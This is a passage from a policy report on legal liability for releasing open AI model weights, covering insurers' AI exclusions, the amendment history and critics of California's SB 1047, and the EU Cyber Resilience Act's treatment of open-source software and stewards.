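How much this affects releasers is unclear. Insurance Journal found in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use the ISO forms, but nobody knew how many had adopted them. Some insurers may prefer to keep the cover and charge more. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms argues that without exclusions insurers might refuse such customers. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that other policies, such as those for cyber incidents and technology errors, may still cover some AI losses. General liability insurance might not have covered the bank fraud anyway, since the victims lost money but suffered none of the listed injuries.

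The exclusions are also a response to a wider wave of litigation. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits increased 978% between 2021 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up almost a quarter of the cases. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that insurers fear open weights in particular, but they would still leave a releaser without cover if a court held it liable for an injury. Ramakrishnan thinks liability for misuse of general-purpose models is hard to insure in any case, because people can misuse them in so many ways.

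### Whether a statute would make the law clearer

Some supporters of open models want legislation for this reason. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* proposes federal guidelines to clear up legal ambiguities, along with liability shields that vary with the level of risk. In the example, a statute that made $0.2 million of specified testing sufficient would reduce *q* to zero for a publisher who had done it. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, argues that reducing uncertainty tends to increase compliance and private gains. If so, victims would also get some of the benefit of clearer law.

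But a statute achieves this only if compliance protects the releaser from negligence suits as well as the statute's own penalties. In ordinary American tort law, complying with a safety statute usually helps a defendant but does not decide the case. A legislature that adds new duties and leaves negligence law unchanged gives the releaser two standards to predict. An article in Lawfare deliberately proposes a similar combination, in which officials would review AI before it reaches the market, as they do medicines, and product liability suits could follow. The review might make AI safer, but a releaser that passed it could still lose in court.

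Vague wording can also keep a statute from reducing uncertainty. If a statute requires "reasonable care", as SB 1047 did in its final form, courts must interpret the same words that caused the uncertainty in negligence law. The releaser's chance of an adverse verdict may hardly change, while the state becomes another party that can sue. Opponents of such bills are right about this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to state bills that would codify or expand developers' liability for misuse and modification of their models. But codifying the existing duty should chill release less than expanding it, unless the statute attaches larger penalties or makes enforcement more likely.

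A perfectly clear statute can also stop useful releases, as strict liability did in the $50 million example. A 2025 California statute bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which makes the law clearer but leaves defendants worse off. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, suspects that demands for legal certainty are often really disputes about who should gain. That applies here, since a rule that $0.2 million of testing is always enough leaves strangers to bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm.

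Legislators could instead keep flexible wording but require less care, for example by making releasers liable only for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. Calfee and Craswell offer some support for this, finding that an easier standard can offset the excessive care that uncertainty causes. But they concede that little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects verdicts. Schwartz admits a more damaging problem with the whole literature, which is that there is almost no evidence on how often courts get the standard wrong or how defendants respond.

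A list of approved precautions would give releasers the most certainty, but it would probably become outdated. Filtering methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next, so a releaser could comply with the list and still publish something dangerous. An agency could keep the list current, but frequent revisions could cause large swings between certainty and doubt, which Muchmore thinks are worse than a steady, moderate level of uncertainty. Small releasers without lawyers would be the last to learn what had changed.

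## The objection in the fight over California's SB 1047

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March 20 and August 22, 2024, according to the dates in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The bill changed so quickly that even experts lost track, and some of its best-known opponents attacked wording that had already been removed. Others found real problems that a later amendment fixed. Judging these critics fairly requires comparing each claim with the version of the bill that existed when the critic made it.

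### How the wording changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It concerned mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage, damage on that scale from an AI system that commits crimes largely on its own, and other harms of similar gravity. The bill never covered bank fraud of the kind in the university example.

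An early version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), filed on April 8, required developers to determine, before training a large model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, meaning that it would make such a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. Developers had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what outside experts could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. If a developer could not exclude the possibility, a long list of further duties applied.

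The June 5 version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked the capability, and newly defined the term as not requiring full or practical certainty. This test was easier to meet, but it still depended on what the model could do, which a releaser cannot control once strangers start fine-tuning it. The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August required "reasonable care" instead, so a court would have looked mainly at the developer's conduct. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the lawyer Nathan Calvin explains that the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill.

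| | April 8 | June 5 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | As in June, plus large fine-tunes costing over $10 million |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
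| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the control of "a person" | Copies that the developer or a computing provider controls, except those under standard licences | Training, and models that the developer controls |
| Officer's annual statement | Signed certificate with no perjury clause, which applied only when a developer certified a model as safe | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without the perjury clause |
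| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |

The final version was easier on developers than the April version in most ways, but it dropped an exemption. In the spring versions, a developer that could show its model was harmless escaped most of the duties. The final version required everyone who trained a large enough model to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and file statements. By August, opponents therefore had less reason to fear the legal standard and slightly more reason to complain about the cost of compliance.

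### What the final version required

The final version applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model with its own responsible developer. A state agency could change the operation thresholds from 2027. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

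Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a catastrophe, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

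Section 22603(c) went beyond requiring precautions and prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In the $50 million example, a negligence rule confined to precautions allowed the release of a very dangerous model. Under this clause, a developer that tested diligently and found a serious danger could not publish the weights and defend the release by citing its testing.

Under the final version, a developer was also not responsible for harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm done with a combination of software to which its model had contributed nothing material. The bill also excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. These exclusions amount to a marginal-risk test. The first was narrower than it may sound. Calvin explains that it would not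 cover a model that assembled a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers.

Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the price of the computing used in training for the first violation, and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages, legal fees and court orders.

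Supporters and journalists sometimes got this part wrong too. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the fines as applying only when a violation led to one of the listed catastrophes, but the bill's text was broader. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that the AI company Anthropic had persuaded the state to remove the threat of legal action by the attorney general. Legislators removed the penalty for violations that neither caused nor threatened harm, but the attorney general could still take legal action.

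Section 22606 voided any contract term, including one in a model's licence, that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users. It also told courts to disregard company structures that owners had set up unreasonably to avoid paying. The bill left victims' other legal remedies in place, so releasers would have had to meet its standard as well as that of negligence law. Its factors for judging reasonable care, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, were "relevant but not conclusive". The section-by-section summary claims that this was clearer than ordinary tort law. The list did add some clarity, but a developer could have followed its own protocol exactly and still lost in court.

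### Whether small developers came under the bill

Much of the opposition concerned people who could never have afforded to train a covered model. Jeremy Howard raised this concern early in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment to the bill's drafters in late April. Howard runs the research company Answer.AI and created fastai, a widely used set of tools for training models. He argued that the definition of a covered model was so broad that it could include many low-risk open models, and that researchers would censor themselves for fear of triggering the bill.

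Howard's objection had merit. Under the April 8 version, a model could be covered on performance alone, if its training used enough computing to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. Training methods improve, so within a few years a startup or university might have matched that performance at a small fraction of the cost and been covered too. Legislators amended the bill again on April 16, so the wording Howard read may have differed a little. By June 5 they had deleted the performance test and added the $100 million floor, which met most of the objection. His warning that the definition could "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning developers was less accurate, because the penalties were civil and developers risked criminal charges only for lying in a certification.

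The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was still making a version of this argument on August 2, in a letter to Wiener. He had insisted in an earlier letter that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. The firm replied that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, citing the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included modified copies and had no minimum cost.

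But that definition covered the versions of a model that the original developer had to consider, and it didn't make someone who modified the model a developer. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm's note from the same month, explains that the bill defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one on the scale the bill specified. A startup that connected an open model to its own database had no obligations under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong on its main point. It was right that fine-tuning was subject to a separate test, and that this test had no minimum dollar amount until the August amendments added one.

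The letter also argued that many startups would soon cross the threshold. As evidence it counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and companies had trained all three models from scratch, so the count shows little about how many fine-tuners the bill would have covered. The firm also observed that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This is a fair point, but money raised is not the same as the computing cost of a single model, and a startup that spends $100 million on one training run has far more money than a hobbyist or an academic and can probably afford an auditor.

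A university that spent $50,000 fine-tuning an open model that cost more than $100 million to train would not have been a developer under the final version, because its spending fell well below the $10 million floor. It would have owed no protocol, audit or statement, and the attorney general could not have sought a penalty from it under section 22603, even if a stranger misused the result. Calvin stresses that no agency could lower that floor. If the university had trained its own model instead, it would have had to spend more than sixteen times Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for the whole Llama 2 series before the bill applied. A state university might have been exempt even then, since the bill's definition of a "person" lists private bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The university could still have faced an ordinary negligence suit, as it could without SB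 1047.

In a 2024 opinion piece for *Fortune*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, though she conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. She worried that they would cross it if governments invested more in public research. She also described the threshold as either a certain amount of computing or a cost of $100 million, but a California Assembly committee analysis, written before the August amendments, shows that a model had to meet both conditions. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to help academics, though the cluster depended on later funding.

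Li's better argument, which was close to Timothy Lee's, was that students and researchers depend on models that large companies publish. The harm to universities therefore depended on how the bill would affect a company like Meta.

Howard expected such companies to move the work out of California, and thought Americans would come to depend on Chinese models. Andreessen Horowitz made the same prediction in a letter that also complained that the bill required no connection between a developer and the state. The prediction and the complaint are in tension, because moving to Texas would not have helped developers if the bill applied to them everywhere. If moving did help, the models would still have appeared, and the loss would have fallen more on California than on the public.

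### The "kill switch" and the threat of perjury

Li's second complaint was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every large model. She argued that developers would be reluctant to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared those programs might be deleted. This would have been a reasonable reading of the bill four months earlier. The April 8 version defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivative models on any computer in the control of "a person", without specifying which person. Read broadly, that could have required a releaser to shut down copies on other people's computers, which would have been impossible.

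By June 5 the definition of shutdown covered only computers controlled by the original developer or a computing provider. It also excluded any model obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated, which describes an ordinary open licence. Li's August claim that downstream users would lose their copies was therefore at least two months out of date. The final version removed any doubt by limiting shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by the developer". The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, also opposed the bill on behalf of open-source developers, and amendments like this one answered part of its objection.

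Andreessen Horowitz raised a more substantial, related worry that businesses might suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down or delete it. That would have mattered mostly to customers of closed models, because people who had already downloaded open weights would keep them. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's named remedies, though a court could still issue an injunction.

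The complaint about perjury had the clearest basis in the bill's text. The version that Andreessen Horowitz attacked would have required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, the nature and magnitude of the catastrophic harms a model might cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail. Wiener had called talk of criminal liability misleading, arguing that perjury requires purposeful conduct. The firm replied that California law requires willfulness, which includes knowledge of the facts in question, and that an officer would be swearing to forecasts. It predicted that lawyers would advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless.

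Wiener was closer to right about the law, since an honest forecast that turns out to be mistaken is not a lie. But the objection is about fear, and an officer with a family and a cautious lawyer might well decline to sign the certification. The critics won this point when the August amendments replaced it with a statement of compliance that had no perjury clause. After that, warnings about prison no longer applied to the bill.

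### A stranger's cheap fine-tune

Opponents' most serious claim was that the bill would hold developers who released a model responsible for changes other people made to it. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. Months later, a stranger spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, then uses it in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to a power grid.

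It is hard to tell from section 22602(f) whether the stranger's version counted as a "covered model derivative". The definition included unmodified copies, copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software, so someone who deleted a separate safety filter would have made a derivative. For fine-tuned copies, however, the definition referred to computing "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this could include a fine-tune that cost $12 million but excluded one that cost a few thousand dollars.

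This was probably a drafting accident. Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a law firm's account of the July version, lists as derivatives all copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations and mentions no minimum cost. Legislators seem to have added the $10 million phrase in August to protect small fine-tuners, without noticing that it also excluded their models from this definition. A court might have read the phrase as describing the upper limit, which would include cheap fine-tunes again, or it might have applied the phrase as written.

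The gap would have done little to protect the company, because section 22603 applied regardless. The safety protocol had to describe how testing assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The section also prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model itself would "materially enable" a catastrophe. A published model that needs only a few thousand dollars of work before it can attack a power grid arguably does that, however the law classifies the modified copy.

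So the company could have been liable for the attack, but the attorney general would have had to show that it failed in its duties and that the model materially enabled the attack. Never testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the refusals away could be such a failure. Calvin says that the developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Li described the bill as holding both the wrongdoer and the original developer liable for misuse. She was correct that the original developer could be liable, but she left out these conditions.

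The penalty would have been at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, but damages could have been much larger. If the company put the chance of such an attack at 1% and its chance of then losing in court at one half, a $15 million penalty would add $75,000 to its expected costs, and damages of $500 million would add $2.5 million. That is small next to a training budget of $150 million, though a risk of mass casualties would raise it considerably and punitive damages would add more.

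The company already faced some of that exposure, because the owner of the grid could sue it for negligence without a new statute, and the bill preserved that right. Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was narrower than Wiener claimed, because software developers usually have contracts with their users, and courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That is a good argument when a customer loses money, but the bill mostly concerned physical damage to strangers. SB 1047 added a state plaintiff with the resources to sue, a penalty on top of damages, and an explicit duty to anticipate modification.

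Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, went further in June and argued that this duty could block every open model above the threshold. He cited a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model, which reversed the original's answers on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs with about 0.03% of the original computing. Since anyone can change a model with so little computing, he reasoned, nobody can show that a model is safe before release, and a law that demands such proof forbids release. Andrew Ng similarly objected that no developer could guarantee that nobody would ever do $500 million of damage with its model.

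Neither argument fits the June version well. It asked for reasonable assurance about a short list of catastrophic capabilities, and its definition of that phrase did not require certainty. A model that knew nothing useful about weapons or how to hack infrastructure could pass however people fine-tuned it. Howard's example shows that cheap fine-tuning can change what a model will talk about, but not that it can supply expert knowledge the model never had. But he was right about models that do have the knowledge. Wiener had written that a developer who found a dangerous capability would have to install reasonable safeguards. Howard replied that safeguards can be built into a system but not into a model. Data filtering and tamper-resistant training have since weakened that reply without refuting it. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the only reasonable precaution might have been to keep the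 weights private, and supporters such as Yoshua Bengio would have regarded that as the bill working.

Howard also argued that the bill might cover almost nothing. It defined an AI model as something whose outputs can influence its environment, and he contended that a base model doesn't do this because it only predicts missing words. In a note he added later, he said he had learned from the legislature's privacy committee that the definition contained an error and that the drafters had originally meant to regulate systems. Courts would have struggled to accept his reading of the final version, which has rules for copies, fine-tunes and model weights throughout.

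He also believed that regulating release would spare companies such as OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell access and keep their weights. But the bill never applied to release alone. The June version covered any commercial, public or widespread use, and the final one also covered a company's internal use of its model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Closed developers would have needed the same protocols and audits, but they could have met part of the duty after launch, whereas an open developer would have had to do everything beforehand. No amendment removed that disadvantage.

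### What the veto rested on

Opponents continued to fight the bill after the August amendments. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had warned Wiener that it could have unintended consequences for open-source models. She and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom's veto message did not adopt their argument. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He warned only in passing that the bill might curtail innovation, and he did not claim that liability would stop people from publishing weights. He agreed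 with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted severe consequences for bad actors.

Newsom's main criticism is in tension with the chilling-effect objection, because the thresholds he disliked kept the university with its $50,000 fine-tune outside the bill. A law that followed his reasoning and regulated models by risk, regardless of cost, could apply to small releasers that SB 1047 did not cover. Lobbying may have influenced him in ways his veto message does not show, but the veto is not evidence that he thought opponents were right about open models. The bill never took effect, so nobody can check opponents' predictions against what releasers did under it.

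## Open-source software and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A year before the SB 1047 debate, European legislators heard much the same objection to a law that did pass, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Open-source programmers publish code that anyone may read, change and share. They feared that the European Commission's first draft, published in September 2022, would make them responsible for products that other people built with their work. One well-known group warned in 2023 that it might have to stop supplying Europe. Legislators then rewrote the passages that had caused concern, and the Act's first duties took effect in September 2026.

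Open-source software has a lot in common with open weights. Its authors usually earn little from it, cannot recall copies, and rarely know who uses it.

### What the Act requires of manufacturers

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that people can be expected to connect to a device or a network, such as baby monitors, smartwatches and phone apps. The manufacturer is whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even for free.

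Before putting a product on the market, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, remove known exploitable flaws and choose secure default settings. It must also list the product's software components, write technical documentation, check the product against the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, the label manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. After that, it must fix security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter.

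A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

National authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €600 million. They can impose the fine even if the breach harmed nobody. The Act does not set damages for victims. Consumer organizations will be able to bring collective actions over breaches, but compensation for defective software falls mainly under a separate EU directive on product liability. Most of a developer's costs under the Act therefore come from work it can plan for, like the $3 million audit in the earlier example, and only a small part comes from the risk of a ruinous judgment.

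### The draft and the protest

The Commission's draft exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But software given away at no charge could still count as commercial, and the draft's preamble gave charging for technical support as an example. Many free projects sell support, accept donations or sponsorship, or rely on programmers whose employers pay them to contribute. It was hard to tell which of these would make a project commercial, and a commercial project would have had the same duties as a company selling phones.

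The Eclipse Foundation (2023), one of the largest open-source foundations, asked for a clearer exemption in January. It assumed that the draft Act would extend CE marking to software that authors give away under licences disclaiming all liability. The foundation described such licensing as the "social contract" of open source, in which anyone may use the software for any purpose but cannot hold its authors liable.

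The strongest warning came from the Python Software Foundation, which publishes the Python programming language and runs PyPI, the site from which Python users download add-on packages. The foundation's *The EU's Proposed CRA Law May Have Unintended Consequences* (2023), posted in April, reviewed the draft Act together with the EU's proposed product liability rules. Deb Nicholson, the foundation's executive director, wrote that it could be financially liable for any product containing Python code, although it had never earned anything from those products, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Cyber Resilience Act Poses Risk to Open Source Projects* (2023). She argued that the possible costs would make it "impossible in practice" to keep providing Python and PyPI to the European public.

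Here an organization that would have had to make the decision states premise 2 of the objection, that releasers withdraw instead of taking more care. Two things weaken the statement as evidence. Nicholson's fear of paying for every product that contained Python fits the product liability proposal better than the draft Act, which relied on duties and fines. The foundation also could not really have taken Python away from Europeans, because the licence lets anyone copy and redistribute it. Europeans would have lost the official source and turned to unofficial copies, a poor result for a security law.

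Other groups worried more about the workload. The Open Source Initiative's *The ultimate list of reactions to the Cyber Resilience Act* includes a statement by NLnet Labs and three other organizations that write internet infrastructure software. They supported the Act's aim but expected it to strain developers without making their software safer. On 17 April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation and eleven other organizations, including Linux Foundation Europe, published an open letter to the Commission. They predicted a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to ITPro's *EU's Cyber Resilience Act would benefit from US' open source approach* (2023). They also claimed in the letter that more than 70% of the software in Europe was about to be regulated without in-depth consultation. That figure seems to refer to how widely companies use open-source code, so it doesn't show how many projects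 would have had new duties.

In July 2023 a committee of the European Parliament approved a revised draft of the Act. Hall (2023) reported in *Bad News for Open Source* that many open-source organizations still expected it to do damage.

The worst reading of the draft was reasonable, although these groups had an obvious interest in presenting it and lost nothing by predicting disaster. A non-profit that sold support for a free program could not have known from the draft whether it counted as a manufacturer. Legislators had to weigh this uncertainty against a large expected benefit. DevClass cites an official estimate that the Act would cut the cost of security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year, though it also asked how free projects that already lacked funding could afford to comply.

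### What legislators changed

EU negotiators settled the final revisions in December 2023. In *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), the Eclipse Foundation welcomed a text that appeared to "largely exclude the open source community". According to Techzine's *Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so*, the open-source advocate Mirko Boehm is somewhat proud of having influenced the new wording, which replaced a crude division between commercial and non-commercial software.

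The final text keeps the idea of commercial activity but explains it at length, mostly in terms of who makes money from the software. Free software is outside the Act if its maker does not monetize it, even if companies use it. Regular releases and sponsorship by manufacturers do not by themselves make a project commercial, and neither do donations if the project isn't seeking a profit. A non-profit's development work doesn't count as commercial if the organization spends everything it earns, after costs, on its non-profit aims. People who contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for have no duties under the Act.

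The Python Software Foundation had asked for an exemption for public software repositories like PyPI (*EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source*, 2024). Under the Act's final text, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market.

Most of these explanations are in the preamble, which helps courts interpret an EU law but, unlike the articles, does not bind them. The articles state little more than that the Act applies to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A court could therefore still find that the Act covers a project with an unusual source of income, although the preamble weighs strongly against that reading.

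The Act creates a new category, the "open-source software steward", for organizations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to particular free and open-source programs intended for commercial use and keep them viable. Foundations are the typical example. A steward must write a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. It must cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy if they give reasons for asking. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as far as it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for development.

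Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules. As published in 2024, the exemption refers to paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, while the fines for late reporting are in paragraph 2. This was probably a drafting error, since the exemption covers "any infringement" by a steward, and the preamble repeats the point and adds that member states should not impose other financial penalties. The drawback is that a careless foundation faces no fine, so its incentive to follow the rules comes from its reputation and from the companies that depend on its software.

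### A flaw in a video doorbell

Suppose a programmer spends her spare time maintaining a free software library that reads image files, and accepts about €150 a month in donations. A foundation hosts the project and manages its releases. A company with a turnover of €40 million builds the library into a video doorbell. Attackers discover a flaw in the library and use it to break into the doorbells.

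The Act does not require the programmer to report or fix the flaw, even after attacks begin. She does not monetize the library, and only organizations can be stewards.

The foundation is a steward. Once its duties apply, it must report the flaw if it is involved in developing the library, and its policy should already explain how the project deals with such reports. No authority can fine it for reporting late.

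The company must do nearly everything else. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, tell its customers, and repair the doorbells, although it did not write the faulty code. It must also inform whoever maintains the library and, where appropriate, share its fix. Before selling the doorbell, it should have checked whether the library received regular security updates and had any publicly known flaws. If it neglects these duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million, far more than 2.5% of its turnover, which is €1 million.

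Under the 2022 draft, the foundation might well have counted as a manufacturer, with the same duties as the doorbell company but without its revenue. The final Act places those duties on the business that sells the product, which can add the cost to the price of each doorbell.

Suppose the programmer quits her job and sells support contracts for a profit. The preamble treats support priced above its actual cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, so she could become a manufacturer. She would then have to write a risk assessment, attach a CE mark and provide years of fixes. Authorities must consider her size when they set a fine, and they can't fine a small business for missing the 24-hour deadline. But Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that size alone exempts nobody from the Act. She could avoid these duties by refusing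 the contracts and continuing to give the library away. The final Act may therefore discourage people from earning a living from free software, but it gives them little reason to stop publishing it.

### Where the Act stands, and what maintainers know about it

Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) still gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for the main duties, so the EU had not postponed them when the article appeared. Mondaq also dates open-source stewards' reporting duties to December 2027.

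The Commission published its guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, only 46 days before reporting under the Act began. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the 80-page guidance confirms that freely available software is generally exempt unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says the final version defines free and open-source software more broadly, as industry had asked. But the guidance is not binding, and Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

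Many programmers still do not know whether the Act applies to them. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a survey of 843 people, conducted for the Linux Foundation in January 2026. Two-thirds knew the Act only slightly or not at all, compared with 62% of the 685 people in a similar survey a year earlier. The newer survey reached more people outside the foundation's usual audience, which may explain the difference.

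The survey put further questions to 109 people who develop open-source software non-commercially, nearly all of whom the Act exempts. Only 27% thought that it did not apply to them, while 61% were unsure and 13% believed it might affect them. Asked whether the Act made them reconsider contributing, they answered as follows:

| Answer | 2025 (126 developers) | 2026 (109 developers) |
|---|---|---|
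| Will continue as usual | 58% | 58% |
| Concerned, but will continue for now | 25% | 22% |
| Thinking about reducing or stopping | 5% | 6% |
| Don't know | 16% | 15% |

The 6% amounts to six or seven people. They may be this case's clearest example of a chilling effect in Schauer's sense, since they were considering giving up lawful work because of a law that almost certainly does not apply to them. But the share is small and barely moved in a year. It also covers only people who were thinking about stopping. Someone who had already stopped contributing would be less likely to see the survey, which the Linux Foundation circulated among its subscribers, partner communities and social media followers. Most respondents, 59%, said clear information would reassure them, and the Commission had not yet published even its draft guidance when they answered.

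The survey found only 28 stewards, so the figures for them are a rough indication at best. Of the 28, 61% had a security policy for dealing with reported problems, but just 7% had documentation ready that the authorities could easily understand. Half named money as one of their greatest needs. A French survey described in inno³'s *CRA and Open Source* found marked concern about the Act's effect on open source, but only half of its 70 respondents finished it.

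Lawson's figures for manufacturers suggest a less obvious risk to volunteers. When an open-source component in their product has a flaw, 51% of the 219 manufacturers who answered usually wait for the project to release a fix, and 23% patch it themselves. The law makes the manufacturer responsible for the repair, but one with a deadline and no engineer who understands the component will write to the volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer can ignore the emails, but enough of them might persuade her to abandon the project, even if she is exempt from fines.

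There is no well-documented case of a project leaving Europe or closing because of the Act, and the Python Software Foundation still supplies Python and runs PyPI for European users. But the Foundation's 2023 warning was about a draft that legislators then changed, so neither opponents nor supporters of liability can use the outcome to prove whether developers would have left under that draft. The narrower law can't be fully tested until after December 2027, when the full Act applies, and most of the people who raised the alarm will be exempt from it.

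The episode is better evidence of how legislators can respond to the objection. They kept the law but moved its duties away from people who earn nothing from the software. This supports narrowing a rule on AI models more than it supports having no rule.

### How far this carries over to model weights

The Act was not written for bare model weights, and it is doubtful whether it covers them. It defines software as computer code, and weights are a file of numbers that code uses. A company that sells an app with a model inside is more clearly a manufacturer under the Act. Anyone who releases a model without making money from it would be outside the Act anyway.

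A law on model releases could follow the Act in making its coverage depend on who profits. The university group with its minority-language model would be exempt. A company that gave a model away to draw customers to its paid services probably would not, because the preamble counts an intention to make money through a related platform as commercial. This fits the economic case for protecting universities more than platform companies.

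The borrowed exemption would need some changes, because it protects only software whose source code is open and whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Meta's Llama models would fail that test. Many smaller releasers publish weights but not training data, and legislators would have to decide whether such models are open enough.

The larger difficulty is that the doorbell example relies on a company between the free code and the person who gets hurt. That company chose the library and can test and repair it. Its customers want the repair because the attackers threaten them too. In the bank fraud example there is no such company. The fraudster downloads the university's model directly, has no interest in installing a safer version, and will not prepare technical documentation. Moving responsibility downstream works for a hospital that buys a chatbot built on an open model,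 but it does very little about people who misuse the model on purpose.

Whether a developer profits from software is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A flaw in a volunteer's library can spread to thousands of products, but the companies selling those products have a duty to deal with it. If a well-funded non-profit published a model that could help attack a power grid, an exemption based on profit would leave it with no duty to test for that danger. SB 1047 based its coverage on computing costs instead, so it would have covered the non-profit if the model was expensive enough to train.

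A steward category for AI might do better. Under it, non-profit releasers could be asked to test for the most dangerous capabilities, publish a policy and report serious misuse they learn about, without facing fines. This would be a modest amount of work for most university groups. It is much less certain that it would restrain a reckless releaser, because the Act's stewards mostly want their software to be secure already, and someone who publishes a dangerous model may disagree about the danger.

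Exempting a releaser from damages is also harder to justify than exempting it from fines, because fines go to public funds and damages go to the people who were hurt. The doorbell's owners lose no money when the authorities cannot fine the foundation. If a law exempted the university from damages, the victims of the bank fraud would lose their claim against the only defendant they could find, and they would bear the loss themselves unless the state compensated them. European legislators could exempt stewards from fines partly because doing so took no money from victims.

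## EU product liability and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

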